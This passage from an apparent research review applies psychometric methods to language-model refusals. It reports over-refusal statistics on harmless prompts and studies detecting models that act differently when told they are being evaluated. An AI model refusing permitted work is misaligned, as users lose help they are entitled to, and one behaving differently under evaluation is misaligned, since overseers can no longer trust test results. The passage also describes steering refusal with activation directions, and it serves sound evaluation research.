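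log[p / (1 − p)] = a₀θ₀ + a₁θ₁ − b

where θ₀ is the model's level on the general factor and θ₁ its level on the factor for the item's domain. This resembles the earlier log-odds model of refusal, with θ₀ in place of α and θ₁ in place of β, except that items can now differ in how strongly they depend on each.

Suppose researchers give many models four refusal tests about animals, four about privacy and four about fraud, and that every test loads 0.8 on the general factor and 0.4 on the factor for its domain. Tests from different domains then correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and tests from the same domain at 0.64 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.80. The higher correlation within domains is the evidence for domain factors.

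The table shows how to read the animal scores of two invented models, R and S. All values are in standard deviations from the average model, and the general levels are assumed to be known exactly.

| | Model R | Model S |
|---|---|---|
| Level on the general factor | 1.5 | 0 |
| Average score on the four animal tests | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Score predicted from the general factor (0.8 × level) | 1.2 | 0 |
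| Remainder | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Estimated level on the animal factor | 0.76 | 1.14 |

Model R refuses far more animal prompts than model S, but R's general propensity to refuse explains most of its difference from average. Model S has an ordinary general propensity but stands out on animal prompts. The last row multiplies the remainder by 1.90, which is 0.4 / (0.16 + 0.05). The 0.05 is the variance of the noise left after averaging over four tests. Including it pulls the estimate towards zero, because some of the remainder is probably due to chance.

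Without this correction, the average animal score would mainly measure general refusal propensity. In the example, the general factor accounts for 75% of the variance in that score, the animal factor for 19% and noise for 6%. A model that refuses almost everything could even score negative on the animal factor, if it refuses fewer animal prompts than its general propensity predicts. A negative score therefore doesn't show that the model gives animals no weight.

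Like β, a domain factor includes anything else the tests in that domain share, such as a reluctance to discuss slaughter or a scoring rule. *The Dimensionality of the 12-Item General Health Questionnaire (GHQ-12)* discusses models of a distress questionnaire in which the specific factors simply separate the positively phrased items from the negatively phrased ones.

The design needs several tests per domain, because researchers can't separate the domain factor from noise with only one. It also assumes that every item belongs to exactly one domain. *What are the consequences of ignoring cross-loadings in bifactor models?* points out that this is rarely true. The farmer's plan to crowd chickens is about animals, but it is also about the law if it breaches a legal cap on stocking density.

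A good fit also doesn't show that a factor structure is correct. Dunn and McCray (2020), in *The Place of the Bifactor Model in Confirmatory Factor Analysis Investigations*, compared several factor structures on data from an English test and concluded that researchers shouldn't choose between structures on fit alone. Using data on over 4,000 language models and six capability benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues found that flexible factor models could still fit well after they randomly reassigned items to benchmarks. Anyone who finds an "animal factor" should therefore shuffle the domain labels and check that the fit gets clearly worse.

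### Eight safety benchmarks

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) is the largest analysis of this kind for safety. The researchers collected replies from 192 chat models to 5,255 prompts from eight benchmarks. The models ranged from open ones with a billion parameters to proprietary ones such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, and each answered each prompt once. The researchers dropped prompts that had no valid replies or on which all models scored the same, leaving 5,067. They ran the factor analysis on the 134 models with a valid score on every remaining prompt.

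| Benchmark | Prompts | Items | Scoring | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | harmful requests | 296 | model judge | refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | harmful requests | 438 | fine-tuned model | refusal strictness |
| Adversarial Humanities Benchmark | harmful requests in disguise | 676 | model judge | refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | harmless requests that look harmful | 1,318 | model judge | refusal strictness (reversed) |
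| TruthfulQA | questions that invite false answers | 817 | similarity score | truthfulness |
| Do-Not-Answer | harmful requests | 802 | classifier | truthfulness |
| AdvBench | harmful requests | 520 | string match | contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC-Bench | health requests | 200 | string match | contextual harm |

The study uses "AHB" for the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, which has no special connection with animals, although the abbreviation might suggest a test of harm to animals. In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) took harmful requests from an existing collection and rewrote them in styles borrowed from the humanities, keeping the harmful aim. The original requests succeeded in 3.84% of attempts across 31 models, while the benchmark's overall success rate was 55.75%.

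Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted the two-parameter formula to each benchmark separately. The estimates were unstable at first because there were so few models per item. When they split the models into halves and picked the 25 most discriminating AdvBench items in one half, those items kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination in the other. Adding mild prior assumptions about plausible values raised this to 68%. They then ran a factor analysis on the eight estimates for each of the 134 models, using a rotation that allowed the factors to correlate.

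#### Two factors or three?

One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. As a check, the researchers also fitted models with one to four dimensions directly to the item-level replies:

| Dimensions | Variance explained across benchmarks | Item-level gain on held-out models | Item-level BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | | 582,104 |
| 2 | 69% | 14,718 | 570,869 |
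| 3 | 77% | 6,794 | 573,025 |
| 4 | | 2,286 | 582,976 |

The gains are improvements in log-likelihood, which measures how well the fitted items predict the replies of held-out models. They shrink quickly after the second dimension. The BIC is lowest at two dimensions because a third, with its 5,053 additional parameters, raises the penalty by about 24,750 points but improves the fit by only 22,594.

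The criteria for choosing the number of factors also conflicted in the eight-benchmark analysis. A fit index that should exceed 0.95 was 0.88 with two factors and 0.97 with three. One version of parallel analysis kept three factors and another kept two. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues regard "at least two" as the robust conclusion but use three factors to describe the results. That seems fair, because the third factor adds eight percentage points of explained variance, less than the 12.5% that each benchmark contributes to the total variance.

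#### Refusal strictness

The factor the researchers call refusal strictness is the best candidate for a general refusal propensity. Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89, and both correlated negatively with scores on OR-Bench-Hard (between −0.67 and −0.77). Models score higher on OR-Bench-Hard by answering, so those that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often.

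In signal detection terms, the models had quite different thresholds. If thresholds and sensitivities vary independently, and the IRT scores can substitute for z(H) and z(F), correlations of this size imply that the standard deviation of the thresholds is about 1.1 to 1.4 times that of the sensitivities. This estimate is rough, and mislabelled prompts in OR-Bench-Hard may inflate it.

The choice of harmless prompts also affects how strongly safety and over-refusal correlate. Cui and colleagues built OR-Bench-Hard from prompts that several models had already refused, which makes differences in how readily models refuse easier to see. Safety and over-refusal barely correlated in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, where 44 of 72 models refused fewer than a tenth of the harmless instructions.

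An average of all eight safety scores would partly cancel this factor out, because OR-Bench-Hard is scored in the opposite direction. HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard have an average correlation of −0.18 as normally scored and 0.78 once OR-Bench-Hard is reversed. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also selected a 25-item test of refusal strictness, which ranked new models almost as their full scores did (a correlation of 0.94). A researcher studying refusals about animals could run a test like this first and then check whether a model refuses more animal prompts than its strictness predicts.

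#### Truthfulness and contextual harm

The truthfulness factor is almost unrelated to refusal strictness, with a correlation of 0.01. It includes Do-Not-Answer, even though that benchmark consists of harmful requests. Perhaps the benchmark's classifier accepts replies that correct a false claim instead of declining, but the study doesn't test this. Two benchmarks meant to measure refusal of harmful requests can therefore rank models quite differently.

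The contextual harm factor is based on two benchmarks, AdvBench and Health-ORSC-Bench, whose scores correlate at 0.58. Two benchmarks don't determine a factor's loadings well, since a correlation of 0.58 alone is consistent with loadings of 0.76 and 0.76 but also with 0.95 and 0.61. The factor correlates at 0.65 with refusal strictness and differs from it mainly in that its two benchmarks don't share the trade-off with OR-Bench-Hard.

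These are also the only two benchmarks in the suite that use string matching, so the factor may partly reflect the scoring method. String matching would misclassify refusals in unusual words and full answers that include stock warnings. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues don't propose this explanation, which is an inference from their list of scoring methods. Rescoring both benchmarks with a model judge would test it.

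The scoring explanation works only if both benchmarks count a refusal as a success. AdvBench does. Health-ORSC-Bench, by Zhang and colleagues, contains both harmful health requests and harmless rewrites, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues don't specify which of these they used for their 200 items or what counts as a pass. The positive correlation with AdvBench suggests that refusals pass. If the items were harmless and refusing them earned a point, "contextual harm" would be a misleading name for the factor.

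#### Why these factors are not values

None of the eight benchmarks is devoted to a single moral domain such as animals, privacy or fairness. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench each combine many kinds of harm into one score, and the factor analysis uses only that score. If a model went from refusing none of the ten prompts in one SORRY-Bench category to refusing all of them, its overall score would rise by little more than two percentage points. A strong concern specifically for animals would therefore barely show up in this analysis, so its absence from the three factors is not evidence that models lack it.

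To find such a concern, researchers would have to test whether domain labels explain anything after the general factor is removed. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) does this for academic subjects, using 29 models' answers to 428 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark. Subject labels explained only 3.5% of the variance in the main patterns of answers. With the general factor removed, answers to questions in the same subject were hardly more alike than answers to questions in different subjects.

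But a simulation showed that the sample was too small to rule out separate subject factors entirely. The data made factors that correlate with each other at 0.8 or less unlikely, but couldn't exclude more closely correlated ones. Moral domains could easily be that close. If models' concern for animals and concern for privacy correlated at 0.9, for example, a study with 29 models might well miss the difference.

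### Uniform and selective caution

Another experiment by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues shows how a general change in refusals differs from a selective one. They designed it to detect models that behave differently during evaluations, but it is useful here only as a test of measurement. They gave models 196 HarmBench prompts, with a system prompt that announced an evaluation and called for maximum caution. The instruction covered every prompt in some runs, and in others only the category of harm where the model was weakest or only prompts that contained a trigger phrase.

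Caution on every prompt raised the estimated θ by a median of 1.69 logits (log-odds units). For an item with a discrimination of 1 that a model refuses half the time, this would raise the refusal rate to 84%. Selective caution raised θ by only 0.24 to 0.35 logits, which would raise the same rate to 56–59%. An overall refusal score would therefore reflect little of a large change in one domain.

Person-fit statistics are better at detecting selective changes. They measure how surprising a model's pattern of replies is, given its θ. For each item, the researchers take the logarithm of the probability that the formula assigned to the reply the model actually gave, and they add these up to get l. The statistic is

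l_z = (l − expected l) / (standard deviation of l)

so a strongly negative value marks an improbable pattern. Suppose a model's θ implies a 90% chance of refusing each of five easy items and a 10% chance of refusing each of five hard ones. If it refuses all the easy items and none of the hard ones, l_z is 1.05. If it refuses three easy items and two hard ones, it has refused the same number of prompts, but l_z is −3.16.

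Fonseca Rivera and colleagues set the cutoff so that it flagged 10% of 171 unmodified models. These are the results for the cautious runs:

| Where the model had to be cautious | Change in θ | Runs flagged by person-fit |
|---|---|---|
| Every prompt | median of 1.69 | 11 of 31 |
| Its weakest category | 0.24 to 0.35 | 28 of 31 |
| Prompts with a trigger phrase | 0.24 to 0.35 | 29 of 30 |

A uniformly cautious model mostly looks like an ordinary model with a higher θ, so person-fit tends to miss it. Comparing θ with the model's own earlier value detected 84% of the uniform runs. Together, the two checks detected 94% to 97% of runs, whatever the scope of the instruction.

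Person-fit flagged seven of ten runs when the uniform instruction gave the model an incentive to be cautious, compared with two of eleven when the instruction was plain. Perhaps the incentive made models more cautious about some prompts than others, even though the instruction applied to every request.

A domain-specific moral commitment should produce a pattern like those in the selective runs. A model that gives special weight to animals would refuse some animal prompts that other models with the same θ answer, so its responses would fit the formula poorly. But the instructions in those runs were extreme, and the targeted ones applied where the model had most room to change, so a milder disposition would be harder to detect. Person-fit also doesn't identify the cause of a strange pattern. By design, about 17 of the 171 unmodified models fell below the cutoff, and researchers would have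 to sort their surprising replies by domain to learn whether any had an unusual moral profile.

### Differences between models and mechanisms within one

A factor describes how models differ from one another and need not correspond to anything inside a single model. Suppose 50 companies each train a model with two rules, one against helping people hurt animals and one against revealing private data. The rules use separate parts of the network, so deleting one leaves the other intact. More cautious companies train both rules more strongly. Across the 50 models, refusals about animals and refusals about privacy would correlate almost perfectly, and factor analysis would find one general factor. That factor would reflect differences in caution between companies, even though no model would contain a general mechanism for refusing.

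Factor analysis can also miss a mechanism that every model uses for all its refusals. If that mechanism were equally strong in every model, it would produce no differences between models and therefore no factor.

The example of the companies is plausible because language models are not independent samples. Hardy and colleagues note that many entries on public leaderboards are modified versions or mixtures of a few base models. In their data, differences between the contributors who submitted the models accounted for about 9% of the variance in scores, compared with 4% for architecture and 2% for how developers had tuned the models for use. In the study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, 36 of the 192 models came from Alibaba, most of them versions of its Qwen model. If Alibaba trains its models on one broad set of refusals, that choice alone could make scores in several domains correlate across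 much of the sample.

Researchers can get closer to a mechanism by varying a single model. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, used prompts and training to push models towards each of 24 traits, including compliance with harmful requests, and measured how the other traits changed. Across versions of one base model, they found three factors that accounted for about half of the variance. Differences between companies can't explain these factors, because the versions all come from the same model.

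Even so, such factors summarize which traits move together without showing what causes what. A correlation is the same in both directions, but Hunter and colleagues found that the effects of training often weren't. When they trained models on example answers, the effect of raising trait A on trait B only weakly predicted the effect of raising B on A (a correlation of 0.18). The two effects correlated more strongly with reinforcement learning (0.56). The links between traits therefore depend partly on the training method.

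The caution experiment has a similar limit. One instruction raised refusals across all the HarmBench categories, so refusals about different harms can rise together within one model. But the instruction might have acted on a single component that governs every refusal, or on many separate components. The replies would look the same in either case, so telling the two apart requires measuring or changing something inside the network.

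## Differences between harm categories and between developers

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues gave each model a single score for HarmBench, although its prompts range from hacking and harassment to reproducing copyrighted text. A single score loses no information only if general refusal propensity explains the differences between models in every category. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* by analysing the replies prompt by prompt.

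### One score or several?

The replies came from 81 models on HELM Safety, a public leaderboard hosted by Stanford University. Two language models rated the safety of each reply on a five-point scale, and Stewart and colleagues counted a pass only when both gave full marks. Four of the leaderboard's datasets might measure refusal of harmful requests. The average pass rate was between 92% and 94% on three, which left almost no differences to analyse, and 67% on the fourth, HarmBench.

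The study used 398 of HarmBench's 400 prompts and grouped them in two existing ways. The first grouping is by type of request, with 199 direct requests, 99 requests that come with a longer context and 100 requests for copyrighted text. The second is by content and has seven harm domains, including cybercrime, misinformation, and chemical or biological harm. Copyright is a category in both.

To compare the groupings, the researchers hid a random fifth of the replies, fitted item response models to the rest and predicted the hidden ones. They did this for five random splits and measured the error by log-loss:

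log-loss = −(1/n) Σ log p

Here n is the number of hidden replies and p is the probability that the fitted formula gave to the result that occurred. Lower log-loss is better. The last column of the table shows log-loss converted back into an average (geometric mean) probability.

| Structure | Log-loss | Average probability of the actual result |
|---|---|---|
| One dimension, best version | 0.322 | 72% |
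| Two to ten dimensions, no labels | 0.282 to 0.287 | 75% |
| Three request types | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven harm domains | 0.255 | 77% |

Treating the three request types separately predicts results better than the best single dimension in all five splits, so HarmBench measures more than general refusal propensity. But a single dimension comes fairly close. Predicting every result from the overall pass rate of 67% gives a log-loss of about 0.63, which corresponds to an average probability of 53% for the actual result. Using a single dimension and the properties of each prompt raises that probability to 72%, and separating the request types adds another five points.

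Grouping requests by harm domain predicted replies hardly better than grouping them by request type, although it needed 324 more parameters. This gives little support for moral commitments, since the request types differ in the length of their context, which is not a moral difference. A formula that includes both groupings could show how much the domains add.

The factors for direct and contextual requests correlate at 0.785, and those for harm domains other than copyright often correlate at between 0.65 and 0.85. A model that readily refuses requests about cybercrime therefore usually refuses requests about misinformation too. At a correlation of 0.75, refusals in one domain explain 56% of the variance in another. General propensity could account for much of that shared variance, and the remaining 44% may include differences by topic.

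### Why copyright stands apart

Copyright correlates less with the other domains, at 0.34 to 0.64. Stewart and colleagues suggest that these prompts partly test memory. If a user asks for the first chapter of a recent novel, a model that has memorized the chapter must withhold it to pass, but a model that never memorized it can pass without refusing, because it can't reproduce the text.

Company policy could also make copyright different from other harm categories, since reproducing protected text exposes developers to lawsuits and some may guard against this more than others. In the study by Li and colleagues, the noncompliance rate for requests about intellectual property was 100% for GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6, 60% for Llama 3.1 70B, and 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Researchers could tell whether a model failed because of policy or poor memory by checking whether it declines to recite a text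 or tries and gets it wrong.

When Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright prompts, separate factors for direct and contextual requests still predicted better than one factor, with a log-loss of 0.278 against 0.293. That raises the average probability assigned to the observed outcome only from 75% to 76%. The one-factor model also seems to have been poorly fitted. It uses the two-parameter formula, which had a log-loss of 0.470 on the full set of prompts, compared with 0.330 for the simpler Rasch model. The published fit statistics imply that it fitted the training data worse too, although it should fit them at least as well because it includes the Rasch model as a special case. The fitting procedure probably went wrong, and a better-fitted single factor might close the small gap that remains without the copyright prompts.

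### Comparing developers prompt by prompt

Differential item functioning (DIF) occurs when groups of models matched on the measured trait answer an item differently. If only general refusal propensity influenced replies, an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model with the same propensity would be equally likely to pass any given prompt.

Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic ones. They estimated each model's propensity θ from its replies to all 398 prompts and sorted the models into three bands. Then, for each prompt, they counted passes and failures within each band. The counts for one prompt might look like this (the numbers are invented):

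| Band | OpenAI: pass, fail | Anthropic: pass, fail |
|---|---|---|
| Low θ | 2, 5 | 2, 1 |
| Middle θ | 4, 3 | 3, 1 |
| High θ | 6, 1 | 4, 0 |

The Mantel-Haenszel method combines the bands into one odds ratio:

α = Σ(A · D / N) / Σ(B · C / N)

A and B are OpenAI's passes and failures in a band, C and D are Anthropic's, and N is the number of models in the band. In the example, α is 0.56 / 2.18, or 0.26, so the odds of a pass are about 3.9 times as high for an Anthropic model as for an OpenAI model in the same band.

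Chance can produce large ratios in samples this small, so the researchers simulated 5,000 sets of replies in which the developer made no difference and recorded the most extreme ratio in each set. They flagged a prompt only if its actual ratio was more extreme than 95% of those simulated ratios. As a check, they ran a logistic regression that used θ directly instead of bands.

| Score used to match the models | Prompts flagged, Mantel-Haenszel | Prompts flagged, logistic regression |
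|---|---|---|
| One score for all of HarmBench | 13 | 17 |
| Three request-type scores | 1 | 2 |
| Seven harm-domain scores | 2 | 5 |

Thirteen prompts separated the two developers when the researchers matched models on a single score, but only one did when they matched models separately on each request type. When they used harm domains instead, both Mantel-Haenszel flags and four of the five logistic flags were for cybercrime.

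Two groups can differ in average score without differential item functioning (DIF). Closed models passed 78% of HarmBench and open models 51%, but no prompt showed DIF between the two groups after matching.

### Why most of the flags disappeared

One possible reason is that matching on the single score paired the wrong models. Suppose two developers' models typically pass 80% of the ordinary harmful prompts, but the first developer's models pass 50% of the copyright prompts and the second's pass 90%. A typical model from the first developer passes about 72% of HarmBench. A model from the second developer with the same total would pass only 67% of the ordinary prompts. Matching on the total would therefore pair typical models from the first developer with unusually lenient models from the second, and the developers would appear to differ on ordinary prompts. Matching on each type of request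 would remove this effect.

The other possibility is that the developers do treat some domains differently and the finer matching hides it. Suppose one developer's models refuse 60% of cybercrime requests on average and another's refuse 80%, with no difference in other domains. If researchers match models on their cybercrime scores, they compare the first developer's strictest models with the second's most lenient. Those models refuse cybercrime requests about equally often, so few prompts show a difference between the developers, even though their policies differ.

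Both accounts predict a drop like the one from 13 flags to one. The data can't distinguish between them because the scores used for matching come from the same prompts that the researchers then test, so Stewart and colleagues decline to conclude that there are no real differences. Matching on prompts from other domains would be more informative. If models that scored alike on those prompts still differed on cybercrime, the difference would be hard to attribute to the matching.

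The strict cutoff also misses smaller differences. With a looser cutoff, which each prompt has a 5% chance of passing by luck, 94 prompts passed under the single score and 50 under the three request-type scores, compared with about 20 expected by luck alone. Small differences between developers therefore seem to remain on many prompts even after the finer matching.

These counts depend on few models, and models from one company again aren't independent. The 11 Anthropic entries include Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 twice each, with and without extended reasoning. A single reply can also change the result. In the invented example, the odds ratio would have fallen from 3.9 to 1.9 if one of the four Anthropic models in the high band had failed.

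Studies of capabilities can draw on far more models. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) looked for DIF between five families of models, such as Llama and Qwen, on five tests of knowledge and reasoning, each with data on at least 1,800 models. They split the data into halves, keeping each owner's models in the same half, and used at most five models per owner and family to limit the influence of any one owner. Family differences found in one half reappeared in the other, but the halves are not fully independent because many owners modify the same base models. They also matched models on between 8 and 128 dimensions, because a test that measures several abilities can produce apparent DIF.

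They then rescored each test using only the half of the prompts on which model families differed least. On four of the five tests, this reversed the order of 31% to 47% of the pairs of models from different families that had scored within one percentage point of each other. Random halves with the same make-up reversed 11% to 25%. Refusal scores may behave differently, but a one-point lead in refusals is probably no more reliable than a one-point lead on these tests.

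### Refusal profiles by topic

Refusal rates by category show more directly how developers differ. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) tested 56 models on 440 harmful requests, ten in each of 44 categories. It counted a reply as a refusal unless it contained substantial help with the request. The models behaved largely alike on some topics, helping on average with only 9% to 11% of requests concerning harassment, sexual crimes and crimes against children. They differed on others, such as legal advice, where Gemini 1.5 Flash refused every request while most models answered freely.

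OpenAI's models before GPT-4o mostly refused to give advice on adult topics. GPT-4o usually gave it, but still refused every request to write explicit sexual content. Xie and colleagues note that both results match the *Model Spec* of May 2024, which allowed discussion of adult topics but not erotica. A model's refusal profile can therefore follow a company document quite closely. Profiles can also change quickly between versions. Gemini Pro helped with 33% of the harmful requests, but the later Gemini 1.5 models helped with about 7%.

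Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, used AI models to write more than 300,000 requests that set two values against each other. One asks for an exciting story about teenage shoplifters with no moral lesson. They studied refusals by 12 models on about 44,000 requests that had sharply divided the models. OpenAI's models gave flat refusals more often on chemical risks than on other topics, and Claude Opus 4 did so on biological risks. Claude models tended to explain their refusals, whereas OpenAI's o3 gave the most direct refusals of any model. A ranking of developers would therefore depend on whether a study counted only flat refusals. The rates also exaggerate everyday differences between models, because the researchers chose requests on which the models disagreed.

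The figures from Li and colleagues cover newer models. They show the percentage of replies that failed to comply in five of 14 harm categories, and overall:

| Category | GPT-5.3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4.20 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 100% | 100% | 92% | 92% | 85% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 89% | 50% | 75% | 86% | 57% |
| Intellectual property | 100% | 100% | 56% | 70% | 70% |
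| Defamation | 83% | 92% | 17% | 83% | 42% |
| Specialized advice | 50% | 60% | 40% | 40% | 30% |
| All 14 categories | 88% | 88% | 61% | 78% | 64% |

GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6 have the same overall rate but appear to differ widely on weapons. That category has only ten prompts, so the gap amounts to three or four replies and could well be chance. The rates also exclude six Opus 4.6 replies that filters blocked. If four of those concerned weapons, for example, Opus 4.6's 50% rate in that category would mean three failures to comply in the six remaining replies, and a user would have gone without help on seven of the ten prompts.

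Nearly every model refuses nearly every request about violent crime, so this category can't show whether one developer's models would also refuse much milder requests.

### Filters and differences within a topic

Anthropic's models stand out most clearly in biology, but the models themselves may not be the cause. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues attribute Claude Opus 4's biology refusals to a classifier that Anthropic runs alongside the model to block dangerous content. In one case, Opus refused to outline a course of study in synthetic biology.

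*RefusalBench*, the test of biology requests, found the same pattern in newer models. Across 18 models, the odds of a refusal were 21 times as high for Anthropic's four as for the rest. *RefusalBench* interprets this as an effect of Anthropic's whole service rather than of the trained model alone. Nearly all of the refusals (99.8%) gave the same kind of reason, as stock messages from a filter would. Changing the system prompt changed the refusal rates of two Anthropic models by at most 6.7 percentage points, but those of three other companies' models by 27 to 87 points. A filter that ignores the system prompt would explain this difference.

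The estimate of 21 has a 95% confidence interval of 15 to 30 if the analysis accounts only for similar replies to the same prompt, and 6 to 78 if it accounts for similar replies from the same model. The wider interval is more realistic, because the comparison is between companies and one of them supplied only four models. Two of those, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, disagreed on just six of about 700 paired replies.

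Refusals also varied by task within biology, which a single refusal rate for the field would not show. For harmless human proteins, Anthropic's models refused 10% of requests to predict a protein's structure but 84% of requests to design an enzyme. For pathogens at the middle level of risk, they refused 35% of requests for data-analysis scripts and all other requests. At the highest level they refused everything, which hides any difference between tasks. GPT-5.5 showed a nearly opposite pattern overall, refusing 97% of scripting requests and 57% of structure requests.

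### What a distinctive profile leaves open

If two models answer the same prompts and their profiles differ by more than chance, general refusal propensity can't fully explain the difference. At least one of the models, or the service around it, follows a policy that varies by topic. A moral value could produce such a policy, but so could a filter or a company's wish to avoid liability. Gemini 1.5 Flash's refusal to give legal advice looks more like caution about unqualified advice than a moral commitment.

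The reasons models give for refusing don't establish whether a refusal comes from a general tendency to refuse or from a moral commitment specific to the domain. Li and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals, while GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals. Yet both models refused every request about violent crime.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues tried to measure more than refusals by having Claude Opus 4 list the values that distinguished each model's replies. Claude models more often expressed "ethical responsibility", OpenAI's models efficiency, and Gemini emotional depth. This is somewhat better evidence of values, since it draws on what the replies say as well as whether the model complied. But a Claude model was judging its own company's models, and some of the ethical language may come from the explanations that Claude models give when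 they refuse.

*SORRY-Bench* has 44 categories, including one for animal-related crimes. If a model refused all ten prompts in that category but helped with most other harmful requests, it would have a policy on animal-related crimes that its general propensity to refuse doesn't explain. Those ten refusals wouldn't reliably predict whether the model would write the chicken farmer's plan, because the plan wouldn't be a crime if it stayed within the legal limit on stocking density.

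## Refusal inside the network: shared and category-specific components

Researchers examine the internals of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to find out whether a model uses the same mechanism to refuse requests about animals and requests about fraud.

### Activations, directions and features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For every token, each layer produces a list of numbers called an activation. Gemma-2-9B, a Google model from 2024, has 42 layers, and each of its activations has 3,584 numbers.

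It helps to picture an activation as a point in a space with 3,584 dimensions. A direction is then a way of moving through that space. For a refusal direction, researchers average the activations for refused prompts and for answered prompts, at the same layer and token, and take the difference:

r = mean(refused) − mean(answered)

They compare two directions by cosine similarity,

cos(a, b) = a · b / (|a| |b|)

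which is 1 if the directions coincide, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. If activations spread evenly over all 3,584 dimensions, two random directions would almost always have a cosine within 0.05 of zero.

A direction only summarizes a difference between two sets of prompts. To learn whether it affects behaviour, researchers steer the model, which means they add some multiple of the direction to its activations as it runs and see how the replies change.

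A sparse autoencoder, a second and smaller network, gives a finer description by rewriting each activation as a sum of a few "features" from a dictionary of many thousands. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something recognizable, such as a request for medical advice. Researchers name each feature after the prompts that activate it most.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) found that one direction largely controlled refusal in each of 13 open chat models. But the paper treated all harmful requests as a single group, so different kinds of refusal could still have their own directions.

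### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed separate directions for 11 sets of prompts from four existing datasets. Some sets were harmful, such as requests for hate speech or help with a crime. In others, the user left out necessary information, wanted something the model can't do, or treated the model as a person. Each direction came from 32 prompts that called for a refusal and 32 ordinary ones. The researchers used Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B.

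In Gemma, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6. These are some of the exact values:

| | Crime | Hate speech | Inappropriate topics | Unqualified advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 1 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Hate speech | 0.92 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Inappropriate topics | 0.81 | 0.86 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Incomplete request | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Unsupported request | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.62 |

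The refusal directions for the first four categories, all from SORRY-Bench, are much more similar to one another than to the directions for incomplete or unsupported requests. Still, they differ from one another by more than sampling noise. Two separate samples from the same SORRY-Bench category gave nearly identical directions, with a cosine of about 0.98 or 0.99.

None of the 11 sets isolates a moral domain such as animals, since the study merged SORRY-Bench's categories into four broad groups.

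### What a cosine of 0.5 can mean

Two refusal directions can have a cosine of 0.5, which would suggest a partly shared mechanism, even when the model refuses in exactly the same way in both cases. Suppose an activation has three numbers. The first rises when the model is about to refuse, the second when the topic is animals and the third when the topic is fraud. Ordinary prompts average (0, 0, 0), refused animal prompts (1, 1, 0) and refused fraud prompts (1, 0, 1). Subtracting the ordinary average from each refused average gives two refusal directions with a cosine of 0.5, and they differ only in the topic numbers.

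The ordinary prompts can also make directions look similar when they share no refusal component. Suppose now that the first number rises for simple factual questions. Ordinary prompts average (1, 0, 0), animal prompts (0, 1, 0) and fraud prompts (0, 0, 1). Subtracting the ordinary average gives (−1, 1, 0) and (−1, 0, 1), which again have a cosine of 0.5. Joad and colleagues used the same pool of ordinary prompts for every set except the one from XSTest, so their cosines may partly reflect that pool.

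Matched controls would solve both problems in these examples. In the first example, the controls would average (0, 1, 0) for animals and (0, 0, 1) for fraud. Both refusal directions would then be (1, 0, 0), with a cosine of 1.

Joad and colleagues checked whether topic explains their results. A language model labelled the subject of every prompt that called for a refusal, without being given its category, and the researchers merged the labels into 18 subjects. The largest, violence and weapons, covered 12% of the prompts. Politics and law appeared in all 11 sets, and technology and health in ten each, so no category of refusal amounts to a single topic. But two sets that both include politics can still have very different mixtures of topics, which would affect their averages.

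In a second check, they kept the topic of the prompts and changed the type of refusal. In one case, they rewrote prompts from a safety category as requests for something a model can't do, recomputed the direction and used it to steer Gemma on 50 harmful prompts. Replies that cited the model's own limits rose from 6 to 26. Three rewrites in the opposite direction raised the number of safety explanations from 26 to between 30 and 33, which could be chance, and the other two had no measurable effect. The type of refusal seems to matter apart from topic in at least one case, but rewriting also changes the wording, and this check doesn't separate the effect of wording from that of refusal type.

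### A common control with different styles

The 11 directions differ, but steering with any of them had about the same effect on how often the models refused. The test set had 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each group. Strong steering with any of the directions made Gemma refuse 92% to 100% of the harmful prompts and 93% to 100% of the harmless ones.

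Some of this agreement is inevitable, because models that refuse nearly everything can't differ much. With weaker steering, Gemma refused 38% to 40% of harmless prompts under the four directions that came from incomplete, unanswerable, unsupported or humanizing requests, and 56% to 82% under the other seven. The average threshold (c), calculated from refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts, is −0.62 for the first group and −1.22 for the second. Average sensitivity (d′) is similar, at 1.83 and 1.66. The directions therefore seem mainly to shift the refusal threshold, some further than others. The figures for weaker steering need caution, because some of the rates for harmless prompts are below the unsteered 50%, which conflicts with the paper's statement that both rates rise with steering strength.

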